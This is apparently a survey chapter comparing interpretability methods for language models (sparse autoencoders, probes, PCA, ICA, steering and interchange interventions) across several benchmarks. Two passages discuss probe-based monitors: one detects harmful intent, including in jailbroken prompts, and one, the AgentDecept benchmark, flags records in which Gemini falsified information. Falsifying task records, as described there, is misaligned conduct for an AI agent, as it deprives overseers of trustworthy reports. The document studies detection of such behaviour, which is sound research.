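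### Whether this was a test of autoencoders

In a public exchange with the DeepMind team, Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to how the team had framed its result. He argued that sparse probing tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, not whether an SAE has found a complete set of clear concepts. Such classifiers might not generalize better even if an SAE decomposed every activation perfectly, and a negative result would then count against a hope about interpretability in general. Marks added that a linear probe used only to classify, without anyone examining its direction, isn't really an interpretability method.

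The "living room" failure can illustrate the argument. Suppose the English and French phrases have the directions

$$e=(0.8,\;0.6,\;0),\qquad f=(0.8,\;0,\;0.6),$$

which share a component for the meaning and differ in a component for the language. Suppose also that sentences without the phrase sit at zero. A difference in means trained on English points along $e$. With a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the two classes, it also detects the French phrase, which reads $e\cdot f=0.64$. A perfect dictionary with one latent for each phrase represents the French sentence as 1 on the French latent and 0 on the English one. A sparse probe that selected the English latent during training therefore misses it completely. The sparse code has removed precisely the overlap that let the dense probe generalize. Kantamneni and colleagues did not measure these directions, so whether this happened in Gemma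 is unknown.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and also supervised the 113-dataset study, replied that a complete and clear decomposition should have worked better. Nanda argued that an SAE justified by its usefulness ought to help with tasks like detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse result, but concluded from the size of the gap that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the network's concepts or because the SAE was poor. Nanda stressed that the team's wider loss of confidence in SAEs also came from known flaws, such as absorption, and from disappointing results on other tasks, including steering in the benchmark AxBench.

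Marks seems to be right about the sparse probes. In both invented examples above, the hundred cues and the two languages, a perfect dictionary loses to a dense probe, so losing does not prove that a dictionary is bad. But the objection does not apply to the experiment with reconstructions. Those probes were not limited to a few concepts and would have performed just as well on a decomposition with nothing missing, so their loss is due to the SAE.

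Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this, using a language model instead of a person to identify irrelevant latents to remove. The small, unreliable gains are not encouraging, but the experiment covered only three tasks and relied on automatic descriptions that were sometimes plainly wrong.

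### What a near-perfect probe shows about the network

DeepMind's dense probe shows that a linear rule can separate harmful from harmless requests using Gemma's activations, and that the same rule works on several new kinds of prompt. The probe probably detects more than an upcoming refusal, since prompts kept their harmful label even when the jailbreak succeeded. For someone who wants a monitor that takes little compute, the probe's success is the study's most useful finding.

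The dense probe's accuracy doesn't establish that Gemma has a concept of harmful intent. In the example with 100 cues, the probe is almost perfect even though the network has only directions for the separate cues and no single direction for intent. Smith and colleagues think this could also be true of their own probe. Their experiment didn't change the activations, so it can't show whether the probe's direction affects Gemma's responses. The dense probe's better performance is therefore a limited result, because an SAE is meant to identify the network's own units and a probe isn't.

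A probe may be applied to a different network from the one whose behavior is being studied. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, researchers recorded what Google's Gemini did on a series of tasks and replayed the records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A linear probe on GLM's activations identified the records in which Gemini had falsified something, with an AUROC of 0.979. GLM's activations evidently contain information about falsification in the records it reads, but this result doesn't show what happened inside Gemini when it wrote them.

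The same benchmark also shows that a probe with a high AUROC can miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified records when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Even at the 1% setting, a monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 neutral turns.

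## PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders as unsupervised coordinates

PCA, SAEs and independent component analysis (ICA) all find directions without labels. ICA comes from signal processing, and interpretability researchers have rarely applied it to language models. Each method converts an activation into a new list of numbers, or coordinates, and the researcher then has to work out what each number means. Comparing SAEs with PCA and ICA is in one respect fairer to SAEs than benchmarking them against probes, because the probes learned from labels.

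### What variance cannot separate

Principal components must lie at right angles, which causes trouble whenever two concepts overlap. Suppose two concepts have the directions

$$p=(1,\,0),\qquad q=(0.5,\,0.87),$$

which are 60 degrees apart, and each is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other. PC1 then points halfway between them and carries 75% of the variance. PC2 points along $p-q$. The score on PC1 shows roughly how much of either concept is present and the score on PC2 shows which one, but neither component responds to a single concept.

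If two concepts vary equally, PCA has no preferred axes in the plane they span, even when their directions are at right angles. The same is true of the evenly mixed three-concept plane. Variances in real data are never exactly equal, but when they are close, sampling noise determines which axes PCA returns.

PCA also returns at most 2,304 components for Google's Gemma-2-2B, while public SAEs for the same model have 16,384 latents or more.

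The order of the components can also mislead. PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, but a direction's effect on the output also depends on later layers, which can multiply a small difference by a large weight. A researcher who looks only at the first few components is assuming that the directions with the most variance are also the most important to the network.

### One direction with almost all the variance

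In many language models, the first principal component (PC1) has little to do with what a text means. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token. Early layers produce these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the model's attention mostly regardless of the input.

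A small fraction of tokens can dominate the first principal component (PC1). Suppose 1% of tokens sit 100 units away from the rest along one direction, and the ordinary variation between tokens has a total variance of 1. The variance along the unusual direction is $0.01\times0.99\times100^2=99$, so PC1 accounts for 99% of the total variance but barely distinguishes the remaining tokens from one another.

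In GPT-2, leaving out the first position cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, and the drop in Llama-3.1-8B was about the same. But PC1 still carried 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B without the first position. The share also varies by layer, and was only 11% at the final layer of Pythia-1.4B. Before interpreting PC1, it helps to check how much of its variance comes from a handful of tokens.

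### Why each autoencoder rebuilds PC1 differently

An SAE has to reconstruct this direction along with everything else. It could use one latent that points along PC1, but other solutions are just as accurate. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. Two latents with the directions

$$d_{\pm}=\cos\theta\; v\pm\sin\theta\; u$$

and equal strengths of $a/(2\cos\theta)$ add up to exactly $a\,v$, because their sideways parts cancel. The TopK rule limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so every choice of $u$ and every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees gives a perfect reconstruction. The random starting weights therefore determine which solution a run reaches. If $\theta$ is 60 degrees, the latents from one run have a cosine similarity of at most 0.25 with those from a run that used a different $u$ at right angles to the first. That is far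 below the 0.7 that counts as a match.

Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents. At most 2.6% of the tiles had a match in another run.

Tiles also look more important than they are under the usual ranking method, which sets each latent to zero and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. In the example with 60 degrees, deleting one of the two latents leaves a squared error of $a^2$, the same as deleting both. Three quarters of that error lies along $u$, where the original activation had no component. Consistent with this, in four of the models, removing only the part of each top-ranked latent that lay outside PC1 worsened prediction 88% to 100% as much as removing the whole latent did.

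As a result, the top-ranked latents in GPT-2's dictionary are the least reproducible. About 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. This matters because researchers commonly pick latents for closer study from the top of such rankings. In the two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 carried 70% and 78% of the variance, about 90% of the top latents had matches.

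SAEs with an L1 penalty didn't have this problem either. In the example, a single latent along PC1 has a total strength of $a$, while the two tilted latents have a total of $2a$, so the penalty favors the single latent. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Sparse dictionaries therefore have this fault only when they are trained with certain objectives on models with a dominant PC1.

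### How 99.96% can hide 33%

Massive activations also distort explained variance. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance and $U$ the fraction that an SAE leaves unexplained. The total is a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{total}}=w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}} .$$

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

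In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounted for a fraction $w_1 = 0.99888$ of the total variance, so the total was about 890 times the variance outside PC1. The SAE left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, which a paper could report as 99.96% explained. But the SAE missed 33% of the variance outside PC1 (0.037% × 890).

Ranking models by total variance explained can even put them in the wrong order. For Gemma-2-9B the factor was only 3.3. Its SAE explained less of the total variance than Qwen's (93.3% against 99.96%), but it missed 22% of the variance outside PC1, considerably less than the Qwen SAE.

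Most published dictionaries that Delisle and Tan checked are not badly affected, because their developers normalized the activations or left out special tokens. The median factor was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Google's first set of Gemma SAEs, a public set for Llama, and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, but about 2.1 for Google's newer Gemma Scope 2.

### Removing PC1 before training

The proposed fix uses PCA for PC1, the one direction it describes well. Before training, the researcher computes PC1 and subtracts each activation's projection onto it. The SAE learns to reconstruct what is left, and the researcher adds the projection back to its output before passing the result to the rest of the language model. This preserves the signal required for attention sinks without the SAE having to represent it.

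With this change, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Reconstruction error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen but only 1% to 5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with reconstructions also did 44% less damage. A likely reason for Qwen's improvement is that on tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

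A researcher who already has an SAE can get much of the benefit without retraining by excluding latents with any noticeable alignment to PC1 from the ranking. After this correction, between 77.5% and 96% of the top 50 latents had matches. Delisle and Tan tested whether latents from the corrected ranking are more useful by editing five of them to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, edits using latents from the original top 50 never succeeded, while edits using those from the corrected ranking succeeded 32% of the time. The gains were much smaller in GPT-2 and Qwen, at 9% and 4%.

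The repair barely changed the wider disagreement between runs. Across the whole dictionary, the share of latents with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. Sparse probes on the repaired latents were no better on average, and their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

### Reconstruction with 64 numbers

Delisle and Tan compared how well PCA and SAEs compress the variance outside PC1, allowing each method 64 numbers per activation. Fixed PCA uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token. Adaptive PCA uses the 64 components with the largest scores on each token. The table shows the fraction of this variance each method left unexplained.

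| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

No other fixed set of 64 directions could do better than PCA on the data it was fitted to, so the SAE's advantage must come from using different directions for different tokens. Adaptive PCA adds only that freedom to fixed PCA, and for Llama it closes about a quarter of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE. The remaining three quarters come from the SAE's dictionary, which has four times as many directions as the activation has dimensions and doesn't require them to be orthogonal.

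This is the clearest advantage of SAEs over PCA in the comparisons without labels, and it doesn't seem to be due to overfitting, since the SAE's error for Llama was 0.247 on these activations, which came from the training data, and 0.255 on new text. The comparison slightly favors the SAE because it counts only the 64 numbers and not the information about which latents they belong to. A more serious limitation, clear from the simulations, is that good reconstruction doesn't show that the directions are real concepts. The result does show that activations have a great deal of structure that a few orthogonal axes don't capture.

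### Independent components

ICA first whitens the data by finding the principal components and rescaling each to variance 1. It then rotates the axes until the distribution of scores along each one is as far from Gaussian as possible, whereas PCA chooses its axes by variance.

The two overlapping concepts from the start of this section show why this can work. Their directions were originally 60 degrees apart, but whitening moves them to $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(0.71,\,-0.71)$, which are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would line them up with the concepts. Every direction now has a variance of 1, so we have to find that rotation from the shape of the distribution instead. A sum of independent quantities is closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so an axis that mixes two concepts looks more Gaussian than an axis that follows one.

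A standard measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. For a concept present on 10% of inputs it is 5.1. Along an axis at an angle $\varphi$ to one of the whitened concept directions, it is

$$\kappa(\varphi)=5.1\,\big(\cos^4\varphi+\sin^4\varphi\big).$$

This is about 2.6 when the axes are at 45 degrees, where PCA leaves them. It reaches its maximum of 5.1 when the axes line up with the concepts, so that each score depends on only one concept. The argument holds only if the concepts occur independently, and ICA still returns no more components than there are dimensions. It could find at most two of three concepts in the plane.

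In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using one million activations per layer. Standard ICA software often fails on such data, partly because of massive activations, so they divided every activation by its length before whitening. They also accepted a fit once 95% of the components had converged, instead of the usual 100%, and reduced the number of components if that failed. On GPT-2, the first two changes raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

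The fitted ICA components were more non-Gaussian than random directions, as expected, since ICA maximizes non-Gaussianity. The directions of public SAE latents were also clearly non-Gaussian, which is more informative because SAE training does not directly optimize for this. ICA and SAEs therefore seem to pick up some of the same structure, but the overlap is only partial. When Liu and Han looked for the SAE latent closest to each ICA component, most pairs had a moderate cosine similarity, and some components had no close counterpart.

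In a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE latents mostly responded to a single token or a short span. One ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", which suggests that it responds to a financial context rather than a particular word.

### Which coordinates are easier to interpret

The original argument for sparse dictionaries over PCA was that people or models could describe the dictionaries' directions more easily. In 2023, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, used a procedure from OpenAI to compare automatic description scores for sparse coding, PCA, ICA and individual neurons. Sparse coding scored highest.

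That comparison was probably somewhat unfair to PCA. It covered only 40 to 150 directions per method, which for PCA were those with the highest variance. The top component may reflect massive activations, and the next few often combine many concepts. Liu and Han add that early ICA baselines suffered from unreliable off-the-shelf software.

The scoring procedure may also favor narrow directions. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text an ICA component needed to respond. The less Gaussian a component was, the less text it tended to need, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A direction that responds to one word is easier to describe from its strongest examples than an equally meaningful direction that depends on a whole paragraph. Any test that relies on such descriptions therefore puts PCA's broad directions at a disadvantage.

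In a random sample of 150 ICA components, 50 from each model, expert annotators found labels for 142 and were highly confident in 127. They checked the labels with matched sentences. For example, a GPT-2 component labeled "after" scored −22.4 in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" but only −1.0 with "when" in place of "after". A second expert reviewed the 127 confident labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show that they are easier to label than principal components or SAE latents.

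### SAEBench and its weak metrics

SAEBench has been the standard way to compare SAEs since 2025. Its tests cover concept detection, the quality of automatic descriptions, and the effects of editing latents. Liu and Han, who ran two of these tests, say that its main classical baseline is PCA and that it had not systematically tested ICA.

ICA did about as well as public SAEs and consistently better than PCA in sparse probing on eight labeled datasets, with two layers tested per model. On Gemma 2 2B, ICA also beat smaller Matryoshka SAEs, so making an SAE as compact as ICA isn't enough to make it perform as well.

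When ICA keeps all its components, it describes the same space as PCA, so a dense probe could do equally well with either. Apart from the initial scaling, the two methods differ only in their choice of axes, and ICA's less Gaussian axes concentrate concepts in fewer coordinates. A linear method with a better rotation may therefore still do well in a sparse test where PCA does badly.

The other test, targeted probe perturbation, starts with a probe for each of several classes, such as categories of news. The researcher zeroes the coordinates most associated with one class and measures how much more that class's probe degrades than the others. ICA beat the public SAEs when the number of deleted coordinates was small or medium. The project page *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* points out that the unintended damage grew at 500 coordinates, because 500 is a large part of such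 a compact basis. The test counts the positive and negative sides of each component separately, so 500 is at least 11% of the ICA coordinates for Gemma 2 2B but only 3% of those in an SAE with 16,384 latents.

This second result is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the test is unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench tests by repeating each one on the same SAE, tracking its scores during training, and comparing it with the truth on synthetic data. With 50 latents deleted, the perturbation score averaged 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 50 or more deleted, the score also fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

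On the synthetic data, the correlation between the perturbation score and how closely a dictionary matched the true one was −0.03 with 10 deleted latents and 0.60 with 500. ICA's advantage is therefore greatest in the range where the score tracks dictionary quality least well. Liu and Han cite the audit and advise against relying on this test alone.

A related test, which measures how well deleting latents removes a spurious correlation from a probe, did even worse, ranking a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

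Sparse probing was more reliable. Chanin found that the most reliable version used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, where a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs was meaningful if the probe used five latents. Liu and Han used SAEBench's smaller default set. Even good probing tests can be too easy. On the synthetic data, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy when the probe could use 16 latents, although the average similarity between the SAEs' dictionaries and the true one ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So ICA and an SAE may get the same probing score but differ in how well they recover features.

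Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab reported that DB-KSVD, a version of classical dictionary learning, was competitive with SAEs on all six SAEBench metrics they tested. Given the audit, some of those six results are stronger evidence than others.

Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look at a layer and a complement to SAEs, which they still consider better for finding large numbers of fine-grained features. The evidence supports this limited recommendation. It shows that a small set of well-chosen linear directions is useful, but nothing in it suggests that the set is complete.

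### Three methods on neutrino data

Physics experiments provide many independent measurements for checking an interpretation, while language provides few. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* studied PolarBERT, a transformer that uses simulated light signals from the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice to estimate where a neutrino came from. The network summarizes each event in 256 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries and accepted an interpretation only if it held on new events and after matching events for other properties, such as total brightness.

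Very few latents passed. One responded to bright, clean events, and another to events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which the detector had not fully recorded and which are more likely to be noise. PCA's tenth component (PC10) showed a similar pattern, but a researcher who looked only at the first few components would have missed it. The table gives the AUROC of PC10 and of the most relevant latent for three kinds of event, with the score after matching in parentheses.

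| Events to detect | PC10 | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.846 (0.727) | 0.911 (0.787) |
| Dominated by auxiliary pulses | 0.847 (0.845) | 0.840 (0.854) |
| High total brightness | 0.848 (0.750) | 0.532 (0.516) |

The SAE did better than PCA on clean events, equally well on auxiliary ones, and far worse on brightness. The study counts the SAE's separate latents for clean and auxiliary events as an advantage, but these are opposite ends of one scale, the proportion of auxiliary pulses. A principal component can represent both ends because it can be positive or negative, whereas a latent can't be negative, so an SAE almost has to use at least two. The latent for clean events also distinguished bright clean events from dim ones, so it didn't represent cleanness alone. The separation was not very stable across training runs. The clean latent passed every check in three of four runs, and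 the auxiliary latent in only one.

Supervised probes found more than either. No single latent passed the tests for errors in the estimated direction, but a linear probe for them has a practical use. When physicists keep only the 20% of events that look most reliable, the median error falls from 51 degrees to 20 if they select by total brightness, and to 3.4 if they select with the probe. The clean latent couldn't be used for this because it was active on only about 14% of events and couldn't rank the rest. Probes could also predict several measures of the light pattern's shape, but reaching 90% of the probes' accuracy often took more than a hundred latents.

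The latents with clear meanings hardly mattered for the network's main task. Setting the clean latent to zero changed the average error in direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for unrelated latents that were active equally often. Setting another latent to zero, one that was active on about 40% of events and failed the tests for a specific physical meaning, changed the error by 11 to 15 degrees.

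## Interventions on the network

The neutrino researchers tested whether the network uses a latent by setting it to zero and measuring how the network's output changed. A probe score cannot show this, because a probe applies its own weights to an activation, regardless of what later layers do with that activation.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 and $x$ an activation. Ablation removes the part of $x$ that lies along $v$:

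$$x'=x-(v\cdot x)\,v .$$

The researcher runs the network up to the chosen layer, replaces $x$ with $x'$, runs the remaining layers, and compares the new output with the original. Zero can be an unusual value along a direction, so some researchers use the average value instead.

Steering in the narrow sense adds the direction with some strength $\alpha$:

$$x'=x+\alpha v .$$

An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. It gives the base activation the value that the source has along $v$, and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone:

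$$x_b'=x_b+(v\cdot x_s-v\cdot x_b)\,v .$$

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prefer this method because most other edits give a component a value it never has on a real input.

All three interventions also work with SAE latents, but a latent has two directions. Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the encoder direction determines when the latent is active, and the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the activation. Setting a latent of strength $z$ to zero subtracts $z$ times its decoder direction. A description based on the texts that activate a latent covers only the encoder side, so it may give little information about the effect of editing the latent.

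Liu and Deng multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the network's output weights to predict which tokens the latent promotes. They picked latents that promote a coherent group of tokens, such as forms of the word "freeze", and set 100 of them per layer to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of cases, this changed the score of the latent's top token more than zeroing an equally large latent that promotes no coherent group did. The test confirms that the weights predict a latent's direct effect on its top token, but it doesn't measure wider effects on behavior.

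### Ignored directions and unused routes

A small network shows how decoding and use can differ. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The activation is $(t,\,t,\,0)$, and the later layers compute

$$y=x_1+2x_3 ,$$

answering "true" if $y$ is positive. The table shows what several interventions do to a true statement.

| Intervention | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
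| Ablate the second coordinate | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Swap in the second coordinate of a false statement | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| Swap in the first coordinate of a false statement | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Subtract 1 from the third coordinate | (1, 1, −1) | −1 |
| Swap along (0, 0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

A probe on the second coordinate has perfect accuracy, but the later layers don't use that coordinate, so changing it doesn't affect the answer. The third coordinate is always zero, so it carries no information, but steering along it flips the answer.

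The last row is the most misleading. The direction combines the ignored coordinate with the unused one. Its value differs between true and false statements, and swapping that value produces exactly the output of a false statement. A researcher would probably conclude that the network reads truth along this direction, although truth normally reaches the output only through the first coordinate. The swap creates the activation (1, 0, −1), which never occurs on a real input. A researcher could catch the mistake by swapping the second and third coordinates together, which gives (1, −1, 0) and removes the effect.

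An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. If two coordinates carry the same information and the network uses whichever is larger, removing one changes nothing.

### Early comparisons of steering

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, made one of the first broad comparisons. They tried to make four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, mention ten simple topics such as coffee, chess and San Francisco in response to 210 open-ended prompts. Because the same strength setting can have different effects in different methods, they compared edits that changed the activation by similar relative amounts. They scored how often the topic appeared and whether the text stayed coherent.

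The logit lens, which uses the model's output weights to link directions to tokens, generally worked better than SAEs and probes. This is unsurprising when the topic is a single word or name, because the output weights determine which directions promote a word. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had learned spurious correlations and many SAE latents had wrong labels. Interventions often damaged coherence, and prompting the model instead worked better.

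### AxBench

In the largest comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering at two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of latents in Google's public SAEs, so in principle every concept had a latent.

A language model wrote responses expressing each concept, and Gemma's ordinary responses served as negative examples. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The detection test used about 72 more, including difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

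The steering test measured how well each method could make Gemma include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion gives 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

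The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of additional parameters. ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper, trains a single direction for detection and steering at once.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
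| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Full fine-tuning, which the team tried only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, scored 0.676 at steering.

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference in means but steered worse than the SAE latents, which is the clearest evidence that decoding a concept is different from controlling it. Wu and colleagues also found that using labels to choose the latents greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering.

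A likely reason for the probe's failure is the tilt that Marks and Tegmark described. Let a concept have the direction $p=(1,\,0)$ and an unrelated property the direction $q=(0.8,\,0.6)$. A probe can ignore the property by using the weights $w=(0.6,\,-0.8)$, which are at right angles to $q$. But

$$w=1.67\,p-1.33\,q ,$$

so steering along $w$ removes almost as much of the unrelated property as it adds of the concept. The difference in means avoids this if the property is equally common in both groups.

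The detection scores are weak evidence about Gemma itself, because a classifier that only counted words in the text reached 0.914. The steering scores are better evidence, and they slightly favor the difference in means over SAEs. The difference in means beat the SAE on 59% of concepts, but both were far behind prompting. PCA did badly at both detection and steering. Its direction was the first principal component of the positive examples, which is the direction along which those examples vary most and may be unrelated to the concept. Using all the examples instead made no significant difference.

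Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE results are partly due to poor descriptions of the latents, which often cover single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A latent with a wrong description gets a lower benchmark score for not producing something it never represented.

### Choosing latents by their effects

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents for steering. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. In Gemma 2, the first kind is most common in early layers and the second in late ones.

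One way to find latents that affect the output is to list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, strongly activate the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether one of those tokens becomes likely. The resulting output score requires one run of the model per latent and no labeled data. A latent that responded to the word "primary" had an output score near zero, and steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school". A latent that promoted "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

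On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported for SAEs. The new scores are well above those for the difference in means (0.322 and 0.158) and close to those for LoRA (0.602 and 0.580), but about half of those for prompting.

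Filtering explains only part of this gain. Arad and colleagues already got 0.293 and 0.387 before any filtering, possibly because they had drawn different instructions or because the language model's ratings were unstable. At layer 31, most of the improvement over AxBench was present before filtering. Filtering also removes concepts along with their latents, and the remaining concepts may be easier for every method. The scores for the other methods come from AxBench and cover all 500 concepts.

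Two other papers support the point about selection. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), choosing latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token raised steering scores in all three models tested. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior are often not the best for producing it. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that a concept's effect can be split across several latents.

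Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply most directly to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, where they claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They replaced automatic descriptions of latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. A latent received a tag if its activity in a post predicted the tag well. After applying a weak version of Arad and colleagues' filter, they kept up to 50 pairs of latents and tags per forum.

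On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Removing the filter made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from better labels. Prompting also improved, probably because the tags were simpler than AxBench's descriptions, and it still scored higher overall. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed when outputs were scored only on whether they included the concept.

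Jørgensen and Hansen did not use the same concepts and layers as AxBench, and they copied the LoRA score from it. Their results therefore show that well-labeled latents can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that the latents beat LoRA or a difference in means under the same conditions. Their method also needs labeled data, which removes one of the main advantages of an SAE over a difference in means.

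### Swapping one property of a city

Steering tests show whether a direction can change behavior. Interchange interventions can test the more specific claim that a direction carries only one particular variable.

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to test whether changing a feature alters one attribute of an entity and leaves the others unchanged. It uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. Suppose a researcher thinks that a feature encodes a city's continent. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher gives the feature the value it has in a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. With the prompt "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as French. The score is the average of the success rates on these two kinds of test.

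Swapping the whole activation would ideally change every answer, and swapping nothing would change none. Either way, one success rate is 100% and the other is 0%, so the baseline for their average is 50%. On Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts with random orthogonal directions, swaps values along them and adjusts the directions until the model's answers match the predictions. Huang and colleagues point out that SAEs are at a disadvantage in such tests because they don't reconstruct activations perfectly, whereas DAS and PCA only rotate activations and lose no information.

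*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended the approach to other tasks and included part of RAVEL. In the addition task, a model computing 17 + 25 might store that it has to carry a one. The sum 30 + 47 needs no carry, so moving its carry value into the computation of 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. For multiple-choice questions, the variables are the position of the right answer and its letter.

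The benchmark compares DAS with three fixed sets of axes: single neurons (the raw coordinates of the activation), principal components and SAE latents. For each set, the researchers trained a mask to select which axes to swap. All the methods therefore used supervision, but only DAS could learn new directions. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs, averaged over layers and variables. The results cover Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, except those for the carry, which are from Llama alone.

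| Method | Science questions | Simple color questions | Carry in addition | RAVEL cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 82 | 86 | 54 | 65 |
| Neurons | 75 | 75 | 47 | 59 |
| Principal components | 75 | 57 | 37 | 54 |
| SAE latents | 63 | 66 | 38 | 56 |
| Whole activation | 55 | 57 | 35 | 48 |

The supervised subspace came first in all four tasks, as expected of a method trained directly on the score. More surprisingly, neither principal components nor SAE latents were better than raw neurons. PCA matched neurons and clearly beat SAEs on the science questions. It did worse than SAEs on the color questions, perhaps because about 100 examples are too few to estimate good components. On the cities, PCA and SAEs scored only a few points above 50%, which a method can reach without any separation.

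These results are evidence against treating SAE features as ready-made variables, but they don't show that the simplest linear tools are better. The comparison left out ordinary probes and differences in means, and DAS is more complex than either because it needs matched pairs of inputs, a hypothesis about the calculation and many runs of the network. Some of the hypotheses may also be wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no separate carry variable, in which case no method could find one.

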